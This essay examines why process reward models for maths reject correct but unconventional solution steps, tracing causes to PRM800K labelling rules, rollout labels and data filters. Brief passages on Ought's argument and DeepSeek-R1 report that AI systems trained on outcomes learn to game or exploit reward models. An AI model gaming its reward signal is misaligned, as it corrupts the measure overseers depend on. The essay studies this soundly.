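# Why process reward models reject correct but unconventional solution steps

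## What a process reward model scores, and what it means to reject a correct step

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a written solution, mostly in mathematics. A second model, the policy model, writes the solutions. It is usually a large language model that writes out its reasoning line by line before it states an answer. Developers use the scores in two main ways. They can have the policy model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N, or they can use the scores as rewards to train the policy model. If the PRM gives a correct step a low score, best-of-N may pick a worse solution over the one that contains the step, and training may teach the policy model to avoid that kind of step.

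A simpler alternative, the outcome reward model (ORM), gives one score to the whole solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained the ORM on whether the final answer was right, and the PRM on human judgements of each step. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out competition-style problems, and it beat the ORM at every number of candidates they tried. The two training sets were not comparable, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that corrected for this. They attribute the PRM's advantage to step labels showing where a solution went wrong, which can't be learned from the final answer alone.

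Most PRMs read a solution from left to right and score each step as it ends. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) points out that this score depends only on the problem and the steps so far. An odd-looking step therefore gets its score before its purpose is visible. A few designs add a right-to-left pass so that later steps inform the scores of earlier ones; *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) lists one. Generative PRMs write a critique of each step before judging it.

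Software commonly splits a solution into steps at its blank lines, so what counts as one step depends partly on formatting. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when they built *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. Some solutions were divided into many short fragments, while others had several inferences in one long paragraph, so the team had another language model re-split them all before the experts began.

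*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. *ProcessBench* also counts a missing justification as an error if the gap affects the solution's validity. After the first error, it is less clear whether a step is wrong. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later algebra may be flawless but still use the wrong number. Both papers therefore look for the first error and do not judge the steps after it.

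### Two meanings of a step score

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives a step a score of 0.3. This could mean that the step has a 30% chance of being correct, or that a solution continuing from it has a 30% chance of ending in the right answer. Researchers call both kinds of model PRMs and do not always specify which they mean.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do say. Their score is the probability that the current step is correct, given the problem and the steps up to that point, and a footnote warns that other work uses the term for the chance of eventual success. Li and colleagues choose the other reading and define the quality of step t as

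q(t) = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

This second meaning goes back at least to *Math-Shepherd*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They wanted training labels without paying human annotators. Their definition allows rollout labels, for which a model finishes the solution several times from the step and a program counts the correct answers.

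There is a decent argument for the second meaning. Reasoning aims at a well-founded result, so a step that tends to lead to one is a good step, and someone searching with a limited budget wants to know which partial solutions the policy model can finish. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) accept that this quantity is useful, but they argue that a model that predicts future success is a value model and that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. Their usage has not become standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct" but gives a formula only for correctness. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues allow "correctness, plausibility, or progress", though they also describe a model, BiRM, that estimates past correctness and future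 success together.

A correct step can still have a low chance of leading to the right answer if the remaining steps are difficult. Suppose a step is certainly correct, but the solution needs four more steps and the policy model gets each of them right half the time. The chance of a right answer is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. On an easier route, where each of the four remaining steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is 81%, though the first step of each route may be equally correct. A score that estimates this chance also depends on which model finishes the solution, so a stronger model would raise the 6% for the same step.

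One of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues print shows that a step can be correct even when the policy model is unlikely to reach the answer from it. The problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The policy model solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, because the solution needs several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. The solution opens by remarking that 100° is not a special angle, which cannot have raised the chance of success much. Yet the remark is correct, and so is every later line down to the answer, −√3. Their PRM, which was trained on human step labels, ranked this solution above all the others for the problem. So a PRM can recognise a correct solution that the policy model almost never finds. However, this is a single case that the team picked by hand, and the same policy model wrote the solutions in the PRM's training set, so the PRM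 had seen this style of writing in training.

Solutions also often reach the right answer despite a wrong step, especially on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. On problems this hard, a good chance of reaching the right answer is weak evidence that the current step is correct.

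### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection is a correct step, or a wholly correct solution, that the checker marks as wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong step or solution that it marks as correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms for step checking. They are less ambiguous than the usual "false positive" and "false negative", which change meaning from paper to paper.

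Papers use "false positive" in conflicting ways. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues use it for a wrong step with a high score. Jia and colleagues label a partial solution "positive" when it contains an error, so under their convention a false positive would be the reverse, a sound partial solution that the checker flags. Lightman and colleagues use the term in one paper for both a mistake that fools the PRM and a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is entirely about the second kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains some of this inconsistency by noting that whether a right answer with flawed steps counts as a false positive depends on whether the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning or just the answer.

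Zhou and colleagues found false rejections when they had Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, check solutions from *ProcessBench*. One solution correctly computed the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle as 20 square yards. The model marked the step as wrong because the diagram did not make clear which side was the length and which was the width, although the area is the same either way. From cases like this, the team concluded that the model tended to treat points of style as errors of reasoning. They suspected that it had reached its verdict before writing the critique.

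They count a "false rejection" only when a solution contains no errors. If a solution first goes wrong at step 5 and the checker flags step 3 as wrong, they record an inaccurate location instead, even though the checker rejected a correct step. This matters when comparing figures, because a count of false rejections over fully correct solutions misses such cases.

Rates per step also differ a good deal from rates per solution. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate results for several PRMs on *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark that plants particular types of error in correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen family accepted 95.4% of the correct steps, while GenPRM-7B, a generative model, accepted only 52.3%. Even at 95.4%, only about 62% of fully correct ten-step solutions would have every step accepted if the mistakes were independent. The Qwen model also caught just 30.7% of the wrong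 steps, against 73.9% for GenPRM-7B. Judging a PRM requires both its false rejection rate and the share of wrong steps it catches, because a PRM can have a low false rejection rate simply by accepting nearly everything.

### One sum, two routes

One example is the sum of k·C(10, k) for k from 0 to 10, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of ten. The usual solution differentiates the binomial theorem. Another counts the elements of subsets and needs no calculus. The scores below are invented to show what a false rejection would look like.

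| Step | Usual route | Invented score | Complement route | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + x)¹⁰ is the sum of C(10, k)·xᵏ | 0.98 | C(10, k) subsets have k elements, so the sum adds up the sizes of all subsets of a ten-element set | 0.93 |
| 2 | Differentiate: 10(1 + x)⁹ is the sum of k·C(10, k)·xᵏ⁻¹ | 0.96 | Pair each subset with its complement; the two sizes add up to 10 | 0.31 |
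| 3 | Set x = 1: the sum is 10 × 2⁹ = 5120 | 0.97 | The average size is 5, and there are 1024 subsets: 5 × 1024 = 5120 | 0.88 |

All six steps are correct, but with a cut-off at 0.5, the PRM would falsely reject the pairing step. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives 0.91 for the usual route and 0.25 for the complement route. Choosing between these two doesn't affect the answer, since both end in 5120. But if best-of-N compares the complement route with a solution that differentiates correctly, mistakenly writes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 in the last line and scores 0.5 overall, it returns the wrong number.

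The pairing step counts as unconventional here if such steps are rare among the solutions the checker was trained on. Rarity depends on the training set, so nobody can judge it from the step alone, and a study of unusual steps has to report how it measured rarity. It also has to specify which kind of unusualness it means, because a correct step can be unusual in at least four ways.

The complement route uses a different method. A solver could instead keep the usual method and change only the wording or layout, for instance by describing the derivative in prose with no displayed formulas. The mathematics would stay the same, so an experimenter can score both versions of the step and attribute any difference in score to the writing. Changing the wording or layout of the complement argument can't turn it into the derivative.

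A correct solution can also be unusual in its length or order. One solver could add up the terms one by one (10 + 90 + 360 and so on) to reach 5120, and another could state 5120 first and justify it afterwards. In these cases the training or test labels may count against a true step by design. *PRMBench* treats redundancy as an error even where deleting the extra steps would leave a correct solution, so a PRM that accepts a true but needless step is marked as having made a false acceptance. Agrawal and colleagues expanded their training set from about 26,000 pairs to roughly 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as the wrong choice at an earlier point. They grant that the later step may be mathematically valid, but count it as wrong because it comes too early. This may be sensible for guiding a solution one step at a time, but it also trains the model to give low scores to some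 true statements.

Lastly, a step can take longer to check. Suppose a solution goes from the sum to 10 × 2⁹ in a single line. The claim is true and the expression is the familiar one, but the checker has to supply the derivation. Such a step is borderline correct, because *ProcessBench* treats a missing justification as an error when validity depends on it. Human labeling for PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset on which many PRMs train, required computations to be easy to verify.

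These kinds overlap, and the complement route might fit more than one. The 0.31 has three possible explanations. It may come from data bias, if the training solutions contained few complement arguments or had bad labels on the ones they did contain. The same checker would then accept the step after training on better examples. It may reflect a capability ceiling, if the checker, or the person who labels for it, cannot follow why the pairing works. Better examples would not fix that error. Or the score may be accurate, if the PRM learned to predict success and the policy model does finish correctly from that step 31% of the time. The mistake would then be to read the score as a judgment of whether the step is correct. How many of the false rejections that researchers have measured come from each of these causes?

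## How human labels can mark a correct step as bad

A PRM can learn to reject correct steps when the people who label its training data mark such steps as bad. PRM800K, the dataset OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is a useful case because in 2023 OpenAI released the labelling rules along with the labels.

Lightman and colleagues gathered 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After dropping the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeller could not complete, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A single policy model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated all the solutions, so a PRM trained on this data learns from hundreds of thousands of steps produced by one model. The team had trained the policy model on correct solutions in a fixed format, with each step on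 its own line. In the solutions printed in the paper, many steps also begin with "I notice", "I recall" or "I can".

The labellers knew their mathematics. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) recalled that the team eventually recruited maths and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job for slightly better pay. They could presumably follow most solutions to high-school problems given enough time, but the labelling rules limited how long they had.

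### What counted as a bad step

Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. To be neutral, a step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contain "only computations that can be verified easily". A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so the negative label covers both wrong steps and correct steps that failed another requirement.

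OpenAI's written guide for the second phase of labelling, which produced about 95% of the labels, is more specific. Its three ratings are "great", "okay" and "bad". Verifying a great step should take no more than about 30 seconds, with some leeway for a labeller who is rusty in an area such as trigonometry. The labeller may use a calculator for simple arithmetic, but if they feel the need for pencil and paper, the step is bad because the solution has not explained it well enough. A step may rely on a theorem that the labeller can find with a quick web search, but a step that relies on a more obscure theorem is bad.

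Under the guide, a great step should also be something "a smart human might try". A step in a direction that eventually fails can still be great if the failure was not immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from unsuccessful attempts. However, a step is bad if it suggests something unreasonable for the problem or leads straight into an obvious dead end, even if it contains nothing false.

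Steps that are only redundant receive milder labels. In one of the guide's examples, a solution looks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by listing successive powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16). The first few powers are "great", but once the solution is stalling, further powers are only "okay". Lightman and colleagues counted these neutral steps as acceptable when they scored solutions. Counting them as bad lowered the share of problems solved by only 0.8 percentage points.

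The rule about pencil and paper can matter more, as one of the team's printed solutions illustrates. It factors x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 by substituting y = x⁴, factoring the resulting quadratic, applying the Sophie Germain identity to x⁴ + 4 and splitting x⁴ − 1 twice. Each line takes a few seconds to check. Another solver might write the result in a single step:

x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1).

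This is true, but many people would need paper to multiply it out, and under the guide they should then mark the step bad. By contrast, the pairing step in the complement argument for the sum of k·C(10, k) needs neither paper nor a theorem. An unusual method can be easy to check, and a labeller following the guide has no reason to reject it just because it is unusual.

A PRM trained on these labels learns to predict whether a labeller would accept the step. If labellers reject every wrong step, a PRM that fits its labels perfectly gives

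score = Pr(step is correct) × Pr(labeller accepts it, given that it is correct).

Suppose labellers accept only 40% of correct one-line factorisations like the one above. A PRM trained to predict their labels should then score such a step 0.4, even if it can identify the step as correct with certainty. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject the correct step, although the score matches the labels. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

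Rejecting a correct step is data bias if the labeller would have accepted it given five minutes to check it on paper, and a capability ceiling if the labeller could not have followed it at all. The two can't be told apart in the released PRM800K data, because each step has a rating of −1, 0 or +1, and a rarely used flag for steps the labeller did not know how to rate, but no reason for the rating. The ratings also don't show how many of the negative steps are actually correct. Given who the labellers were and how hard the problems were, the time limit seems the likelier cause of most such errors in PRM800K. Harder mathematics would be different, and Lightman warned that labelling solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems would take people with more expertise, who are scarce and expensive.

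### Which solutions the labellers saw

In the first phase, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and the team used it for only about 40,000 labels. In the second phase, the policy model wrote complete solutions in advance. In each of ten rounds, the current PRM ranked the new solutions, labellers received the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, and the team retrained the PRM on the results. Across both phases, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly.

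Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong solutions because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that selecting solutions in a similar way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

But the method mostly finds false acceptances and misses false rejections. Suppose an early version of the PRM gives a low score to a correct solution that uses the complement argument. The solution is not chosen for labelling, both because its score is low and because its final answer is right. No labeller sees it, so the next version of the PRM gets no correction. A small minority of the solutions sent to labellers were correct, either because the team added them by hand or because the automatic grader had misjudged the answer. The paper doesn't test whether this way of choosing solutions made false rejections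 more common, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Labellers could give up on a problem that was taking too long, and the team left such cases out of training. This may have further reduced the number of unusual solutions the PRM learned from, if people tend to give up on solutions that are hard to follow.

Labellers marked 73.1% of all labelled steps as correct, even though the share of correct solutions was low. In the second phase, labelling stopped at the first bad step, so a wrong solution could contribute many good steps before its error. The finished PRM also leaned slightly towards positive labels, so when the team used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM's estimated chance of it being negative was above 20%. There is therefore no sign that the PRM was too strict on average, but it could still be too strict about rare steps, which hardly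 affect an average.

Disagreement among labellers adds some noise. Before the second phase, each labeller answered 30 screening questions, and the team admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. After later checks, the team removed labellers whose work had slipped. Someone who only just passed the screening disagreed with the researchers about a quarter of the time, though others may have done much better. These disagreements could go in either direction, so the 75% threshold is weak evidence of how often labellers rejected correct steps.

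### Rare solutions that the PRM accepted

As a precaution against rejecting unusual methods, the team gave labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one path. A labeller judging the complement argument would not have had the usual calculus solution to compare it with.

Lightman and colleagues also report that their PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the policy model solved only a few percent of the time. Besides the tan 100° problem, they print examples with success rates of 1.7%, 4.5% and 5.8%. In the 5.8% example, the solution tries numbers to find a square root of 2 modulo 23. The team notes that models often go wrong here by falsely claiming that a guess has worked, but these trials were sound and the PRM accepted them. The PRM evidently did not reject every odd step, because in a wrong solution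 to the same problem it accepted one whose justification the team calls strange, then caught the false factorisation on the next line.

I would not put this much weight on the examples without looking at how the team found them.

With about 1,860 attempts per problem, a success rate of 5.8% means roughly 108 correct solutions. The PRM had to rank only one of them first and could have rejected the other 107. The tan 100° problem is a harder test, since a rate of 0.1% leaves about two correct solutions. The team's printed examples show the PRM accepting correct solutions and both catching and missing wrong ones, but never rejecting a correct one. Best-of-N accuracy doesn't show how often the PRM rejects correct solutions, because it depends only on the top-ranked solution.

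A correct solution can also be rare without being unconventional. Lightman described hard trigonometry problems on which 99 solutions might contain an algebra mistake and one might not. The PRM was good at discarding the 99. The remaining solution is rare because it avoids mistakes, and it may use the same method as the others.

### The case for reasoning that people endorse

OpenAI had a safety reason for wanting steps that people could check. Lightman and colleagues cite *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, which distinguishes training a system on its results from training it on whether each part of its work is the right thing to do. A system trained on results will eventually have an incentive to game the measure of those results. If people instead judge each part by the reasons for it, they do not need that measure, and they can supervise work such as long-range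 forecasting, where results may take decades to arrive.

*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023) argues that step labels directly train a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Because the process reward model outperformed the outcome reward model in mathematics, OpenAI described the tax as negative, but cautioned that this result might not hold in other domains.

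On this view, the labeller who rejects the one-line factorisation is helping, because training on the resulting scores encourages a policy model to write out the intermediate lines, which people can then check. Rejecting a correct step does little harm if the model can break it into easier ones, but more if people cannot see the point of the step however carefully the model explains it.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that a proposal by Holden Karnofsky would rule out good actions taken for reasons that people cannot follow. Under the proposal, people judge an AI's planned actions before it carries them out, and the AI learns only from those judgements. Byrnes's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program, which expert commentators at first found baffling. He thinks more thorough audits with help from AI would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. He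 allows that this kind of supervision may not have reduced the performance of systems at the time, and may even have improved it, which fits OpenAI's result. But he expects it to greatly reduce the performance of systems that can work out things their supervisors have not.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue more broadly that if a human rater decides in advance which actions are good, the system cannot discover better strategies that the rater undervalues. They prefer to base rewards on the consequences of actions. Their mathematical example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. A formal proof system accepts any valid step, however odd it looks to a person, but it needs the proof in a formal language, whereas PRMs score ordinary written solutions.

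Move 37 is an imperfect comparison for mathematics, because the merit of a move in Go depends on the rest of the game, while the validity of a step in a proof depends only on what came before it. In principle, one can also divide any valid proof into inferences small enough for a person to check. The objection is therefore weak against labelling steps only for correctness. It is stronger against requiring that a step be reasonable or something a smart human might try, since a labeller may have to judge this before the purpose of the step is clear.

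*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) offers some evidence on how well a model can do without human-endorsed steps. The company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and a required format, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. That reward applied to the language of the reasoning, not to the choice of mathematical steps.

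DeepSeek did not compare R1-Zero with a version trained on human step labels, so its results don't show whether such labels would have held the model back. DeepSeek instead said it avoided PRMs because models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model takes substantial resources. Models exploit these mistakes mainly when the reward model accepts steps it should reject.

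*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also challenges the efficiency argument for step labels. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes is no more statistically difficult than learning from steps. If those assumptions hold in practice, safety becomes a more important reason to use human step labels. Ought had already conceded that training a whole system on a single measure could almost always improve its performance on that measure.

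### Later models that use the labels

PRM800K has remained in use well after the original experiment. *ProcessBench* released Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned on the dataset. ThinkPRM, a generative PRM from 2025, uses about 1% of the labels. Its developers had a language model write critiques of solutions and kept those whose verdicts matched the human labels. If a labeller had marked a correct step as bad because it needed pencil and paper, this filter would discard a critique that rightly accepted the step.

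The labels also affect how researchers measure false rejections. *PRMBench* takes its correct solutions from PRM800K, so human labellers have already accepted their steps. These solutions probably contain few correct steps that take longer to check, so a PRM that rejects such steps could still do well on the benchmark.

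## How automatic labels undervalue unusual steps

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so many developers have software derive the labels from a known final answer or a reference solution. For rollout labels, a model called the completer finishes the solution from each step, and software checks its answers against the known one. Other developers have a model compare each new step with the reference solution. Either method can give a correct step a bad label, because the completer may fail to finish from that step, or the step may belong to a method that the reference does not use.

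### Finishing the solution eight times

The usual method for producing rollout labels comes from *Math-Shepherd*. The team collected solutions to MATH and to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The completer, LLemma-7B, generated eight continuations from each step, which gave the team labels for about 440,000 solutions.

If c of the N continuations reach the right answer, there are two ways to label the step:

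soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

The hard label marks a step as correct if even one continuation succeeds. The team trained its PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found that soft labels worked about as well.

Suppose the completer has probability p of reaching the right answer from a correct step. The hard label is wrong only if all N continuations fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 8, this is about 0.07% when p = 60% and about 66% when p = 5%.

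| Completer's chance of success from a correct step | Average soft label | Chance that the hard label is 0, N = 8 | Chance that the hard label is 0, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.07% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 17% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% | 53% |

A completer that has mostly seen the calculus solution might reach the correct answer from the step that pairs each subset with its complement only 5% of the time. Two out of three hard labels for that step would then be 0, marking it as wrong. A PRM trained on these labels learns to reject the step, even if it could have followed the argument, because the completer's limits have biased its training data. A better completer, with a 60% success rate from the same step, would almost never produce a 0.

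The completer doesn't have to continue with the unusual method, though. It can drop the pairing idea, differentiate the binomial theorem and arrive at 5120, and the pairing step then gets a 1. So an unusual step may still be labeled correctly if the completer can easily solve the problem in the usual way. The risk of a correct step being labeled wrong is greatest on hard problems, where the completer can neither continue the unusual method nor solve the problem with another.

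Rollout labels also rate some steps higher than human labels do, because a step that is hard to check can still be easy to continue from. OpenAI's labellers were supposed to mark the one-line factorisation of x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 as bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it. That line already contains the answer, so a completer has nothing left to do and the hard label is almost certain to be 1.

### More continuations and stricter thresholds

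One remedy is to generate more continuations. If only 5% of continuations from a correct step reach the right answer, it takes 59 to bring the chance that they all fail below one in twenty. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that even eight continuations per step means 80 for a ten-step solution. At 59 per step, the same solution would need 590.

Extra continuations also give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. If it repairs a particular error 5% of the time, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 in 34% of cases with eight continuations and 95% with 59. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels agreed best with human judgement at N = 4 continuations and that agreement fell as N increased, which the team attributes to false acceptances.

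Developers could instead require several successes before they accept a step, but this makes false rejections much more common. If at least four of eight continuations have to succeed, a correct step from which the completer succeeds 60% of the time gets a 0 in 17% of cases, compared with 0.07% when one success is enough. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend accepting a step after a single success, which is the most lenient threshold and the one the standard hard label already uses.

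With more continuations, the soft label for the 5% step settles at 0.05, even though the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving many fully correct steps labels below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. In their experiments, hard and soft labels performed about the same until the team filtered out the noisiest data, after which hard labels did clearly better.

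Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first 0, and Ding and colleagues stop writing continuations there. This makes sense if the step is wrong, but if it is correct, the PRM is trained on a solution that appears to go wrong at the unusual step and then ends. If the later steps had been kept and labeled, the last step of a solution with the right final answer would have earned a 1 automatically, and someone might have noticed a 0 followed by several 1s and checked the step again.

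### How often rollout labels are wrong

Estimates vary widely, largely because the studies use different problems and count different things. *Math-Shepherd* had people check 160 steps from GSM8K and found that hard labels were right for 86% of them. That test used a 70-billion-parameter completer, ten times the size of the one that labelled the full dataset, and well over half of the full dataset consists of harder problems from MATH. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych later repeated the procedure with their own completer and measured 87.3% accuracy on GSM8K and 76.4% on MATH.

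Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) got lower figures in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. Across seven completers, hard labels agreed with the human labels in PRM800K's test set on only 61% to 67% of steps. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since a completer can often finish easily from a correct step that a labeller marked as bad under the pencil-and-paper rule.

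Ding and colleagues used *ProcessBench* to test whether rollouts placed the first error where experts did, or agreed that there was none. With eight continuations per step, the rollouts got this wrong for 51.8% of solutions when the completer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for 56.2% when it was Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are higher partly because one wrong label can make the whole solution count as wrongly labeled.

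All these figures combine false rejections with false acceptances. The best evidence on false rejections alone comes from Rizvi and colleagues, who labelled a small set of solutions by hand (56 from MATH and 30 from GSM8K) and grouped the steps by how they matched a reference solution. Rollouts labelled 67% of correct steps as correct when the step could be judged against at most one reference step, but only 51% when it had to be compared with several, for instance because it merged two reference steps into one.

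Rollouts falsely rejected about a third of the correct steps in the first group and about half in the second. The sample is small, and the difference may arise only because the second group came from harder problems. The steps in the second group are also unusual only in how they divide up the argument. Steps with no counterpart in the reference would be a better test of unusual methods, but the team counts them in the first group.

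Ding and colleagues estimated how often the completer could solve each question from scratch. The rollouts flagged errors too early, rejecting correct steps, mostly on questions that the completer rarely solved. This is expected, since a low p makes eight failures in a row likely. On questions that the completer usually solved, the labels were more accurate, and the remaining mistakes tended to place the error too late.

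A stronger completer should make fewer false rejections, but it may make more false acceptances because it is better at repairing mistakes. This might explain why studies disagree about whether stronger completers help. In *Math-Shepherd*, larger completers gave better labels on grade-school problems. But Xie and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels 63% of the time, slightly less often than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

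*Math-Shepherd* also tested a completer trained without the questions under test, and its labels were markedly worse. The team concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. Such training probably helps most with steps from solutions like those the completer has studied, and it may not help with a step from a different method.

### What a PRM learns from the labels

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by labelling the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, judge each step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and tested both on *ProcessBench*. For comparison, they also trained one PRM on PRM800K and another on the *Math-Shepherd* data. The middle four columns below give the share of fully correct solutions in which each PRM wrongly flagged an error. The last column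 gives the share of faulty solutions from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, in which the PRM found the first error.

| Training labels | GSM8K, false rejections | MATH, false rejections | OlympiadBench, false rejections | Omni-MATH, false rejections | OlympiadBench, errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 solutions | 8.8% | 28.1% | 58.7% | 45.6% | 12.7% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 24.7% |
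| Human labels, PRM800K | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% | 35.7% |
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 4.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The first two rows differ only in the source of the labels. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels rejected 59% of the correct solutions, compared with 3% for the one trained on the judge's labels. The rollout-trained PRM also found fewer of the real errors, so being stricter didn't help it. This is strong evidence that bad labels can cause false rejections in a PRM that could have learned to avoid them.

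The last row shows that rollout labels don't always lead to false rejections. The *Math-Shepherd* labels also come from rollouts, yet the PRM trained on them rejected few correct solutions. It also found hardly any errors, so it seems to have learned to accept almost everything. The two sets of rollout labels differ in their problems, solutions and completers, so the experiment can't show which difference made one PRM strict and the other lenient.

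The table also doesn't show whether the rejected solutions were unusual. They may contain ordinary steps from hard problems that the completer couldn't finish. None of these studies compares error rates for steps that are rare in the training data with those for common steps. The arithmetic implies that rollouts undervalue unusual steps more than common ones only if completers do worse after unusual steps. This seems likely, but it is an assumption.

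### Keeping only the labels that agree

Since rollouts and model judges make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place or both found no error, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The two methods disagreed on the other 60%, but that is not the error rate of the rollout labels, because the judge could also be wrong.

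Does this filter also remove unusual steps? Suppose a correct solution contains one unusual step and is otherwise routine. The completer succeeds from that step 5% of the time, so eight rollouts accept it with a probability of 34%. Suppose the judge accepts it with a probability of 80%, somewhat below the 92.6% of fully correct OlympiadBench solutions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted in *ProcessBench*. If the two verdicts are independent, there are three possible results:

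- Both accept the step with probability 0.34 × 0.80, or 27%, and the filter keeps the solution with the right label.
- Both reject it with probability 0.66 × 0.20, or 13%, and the filter keeps the solution with the wrong label.
- They disagree in the remaining 60% of cases, and the filter discards the solution.

The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 66% to about 33%. However, it discards most of the solutions that contain the unusual step and almost none of the routine solutions that both methods nearly always accept, so the unusual step becomes rarer in the training data. If the completer and the judge tend to fail on the same steps, which is plausible for two language models from the same family, the filter will keep more of the wrong labels than this calculation suggests.

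This is an inference from how the filter works, and the figure for the judge is invented. Zhang and colleagues report how much data the filter removed and how well the resulting PRMs performed, but they don't break down the discarded solutions by type of step. Many of these solutions probably contained real errors that the completer had repaired, and discarding those solutions doesn't harm unusual methods.

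Ding and colleagues filter by question, without a judge. They keep the questions that the completer usually solves and mark every step as correct in solutions that reach the right answer, so they need no rollouts. This helps unusual methods. If the completer can usually solve the problem in some way, a solution that uses the complement argument and ends in 5120 would go into the training data with every step marked correct. But the filter drops questions that the completer rarely solves, along with any unusual steps in their solutions.

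If a solution ends in a wrong answer, Ding and colleagues do use rollouts, and they adjust the labels near the apparent error for the difficulty of the question. They divide the share of continuations that succeed by the completer's success rate from scratch and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a question from scratch 25% of the time and succeeds in one of eight continuations from a step, the label rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

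This adjustment does little to raise the label of an unusual step when the question is easy. Suppose the completer solves the question 90% of the time by the usual method but succeeds in only one of eight continuations from the pairing step. The label rises from 0.125 to 0.14. If all eight continuations fail, the label stays at 0 however hard the question is.

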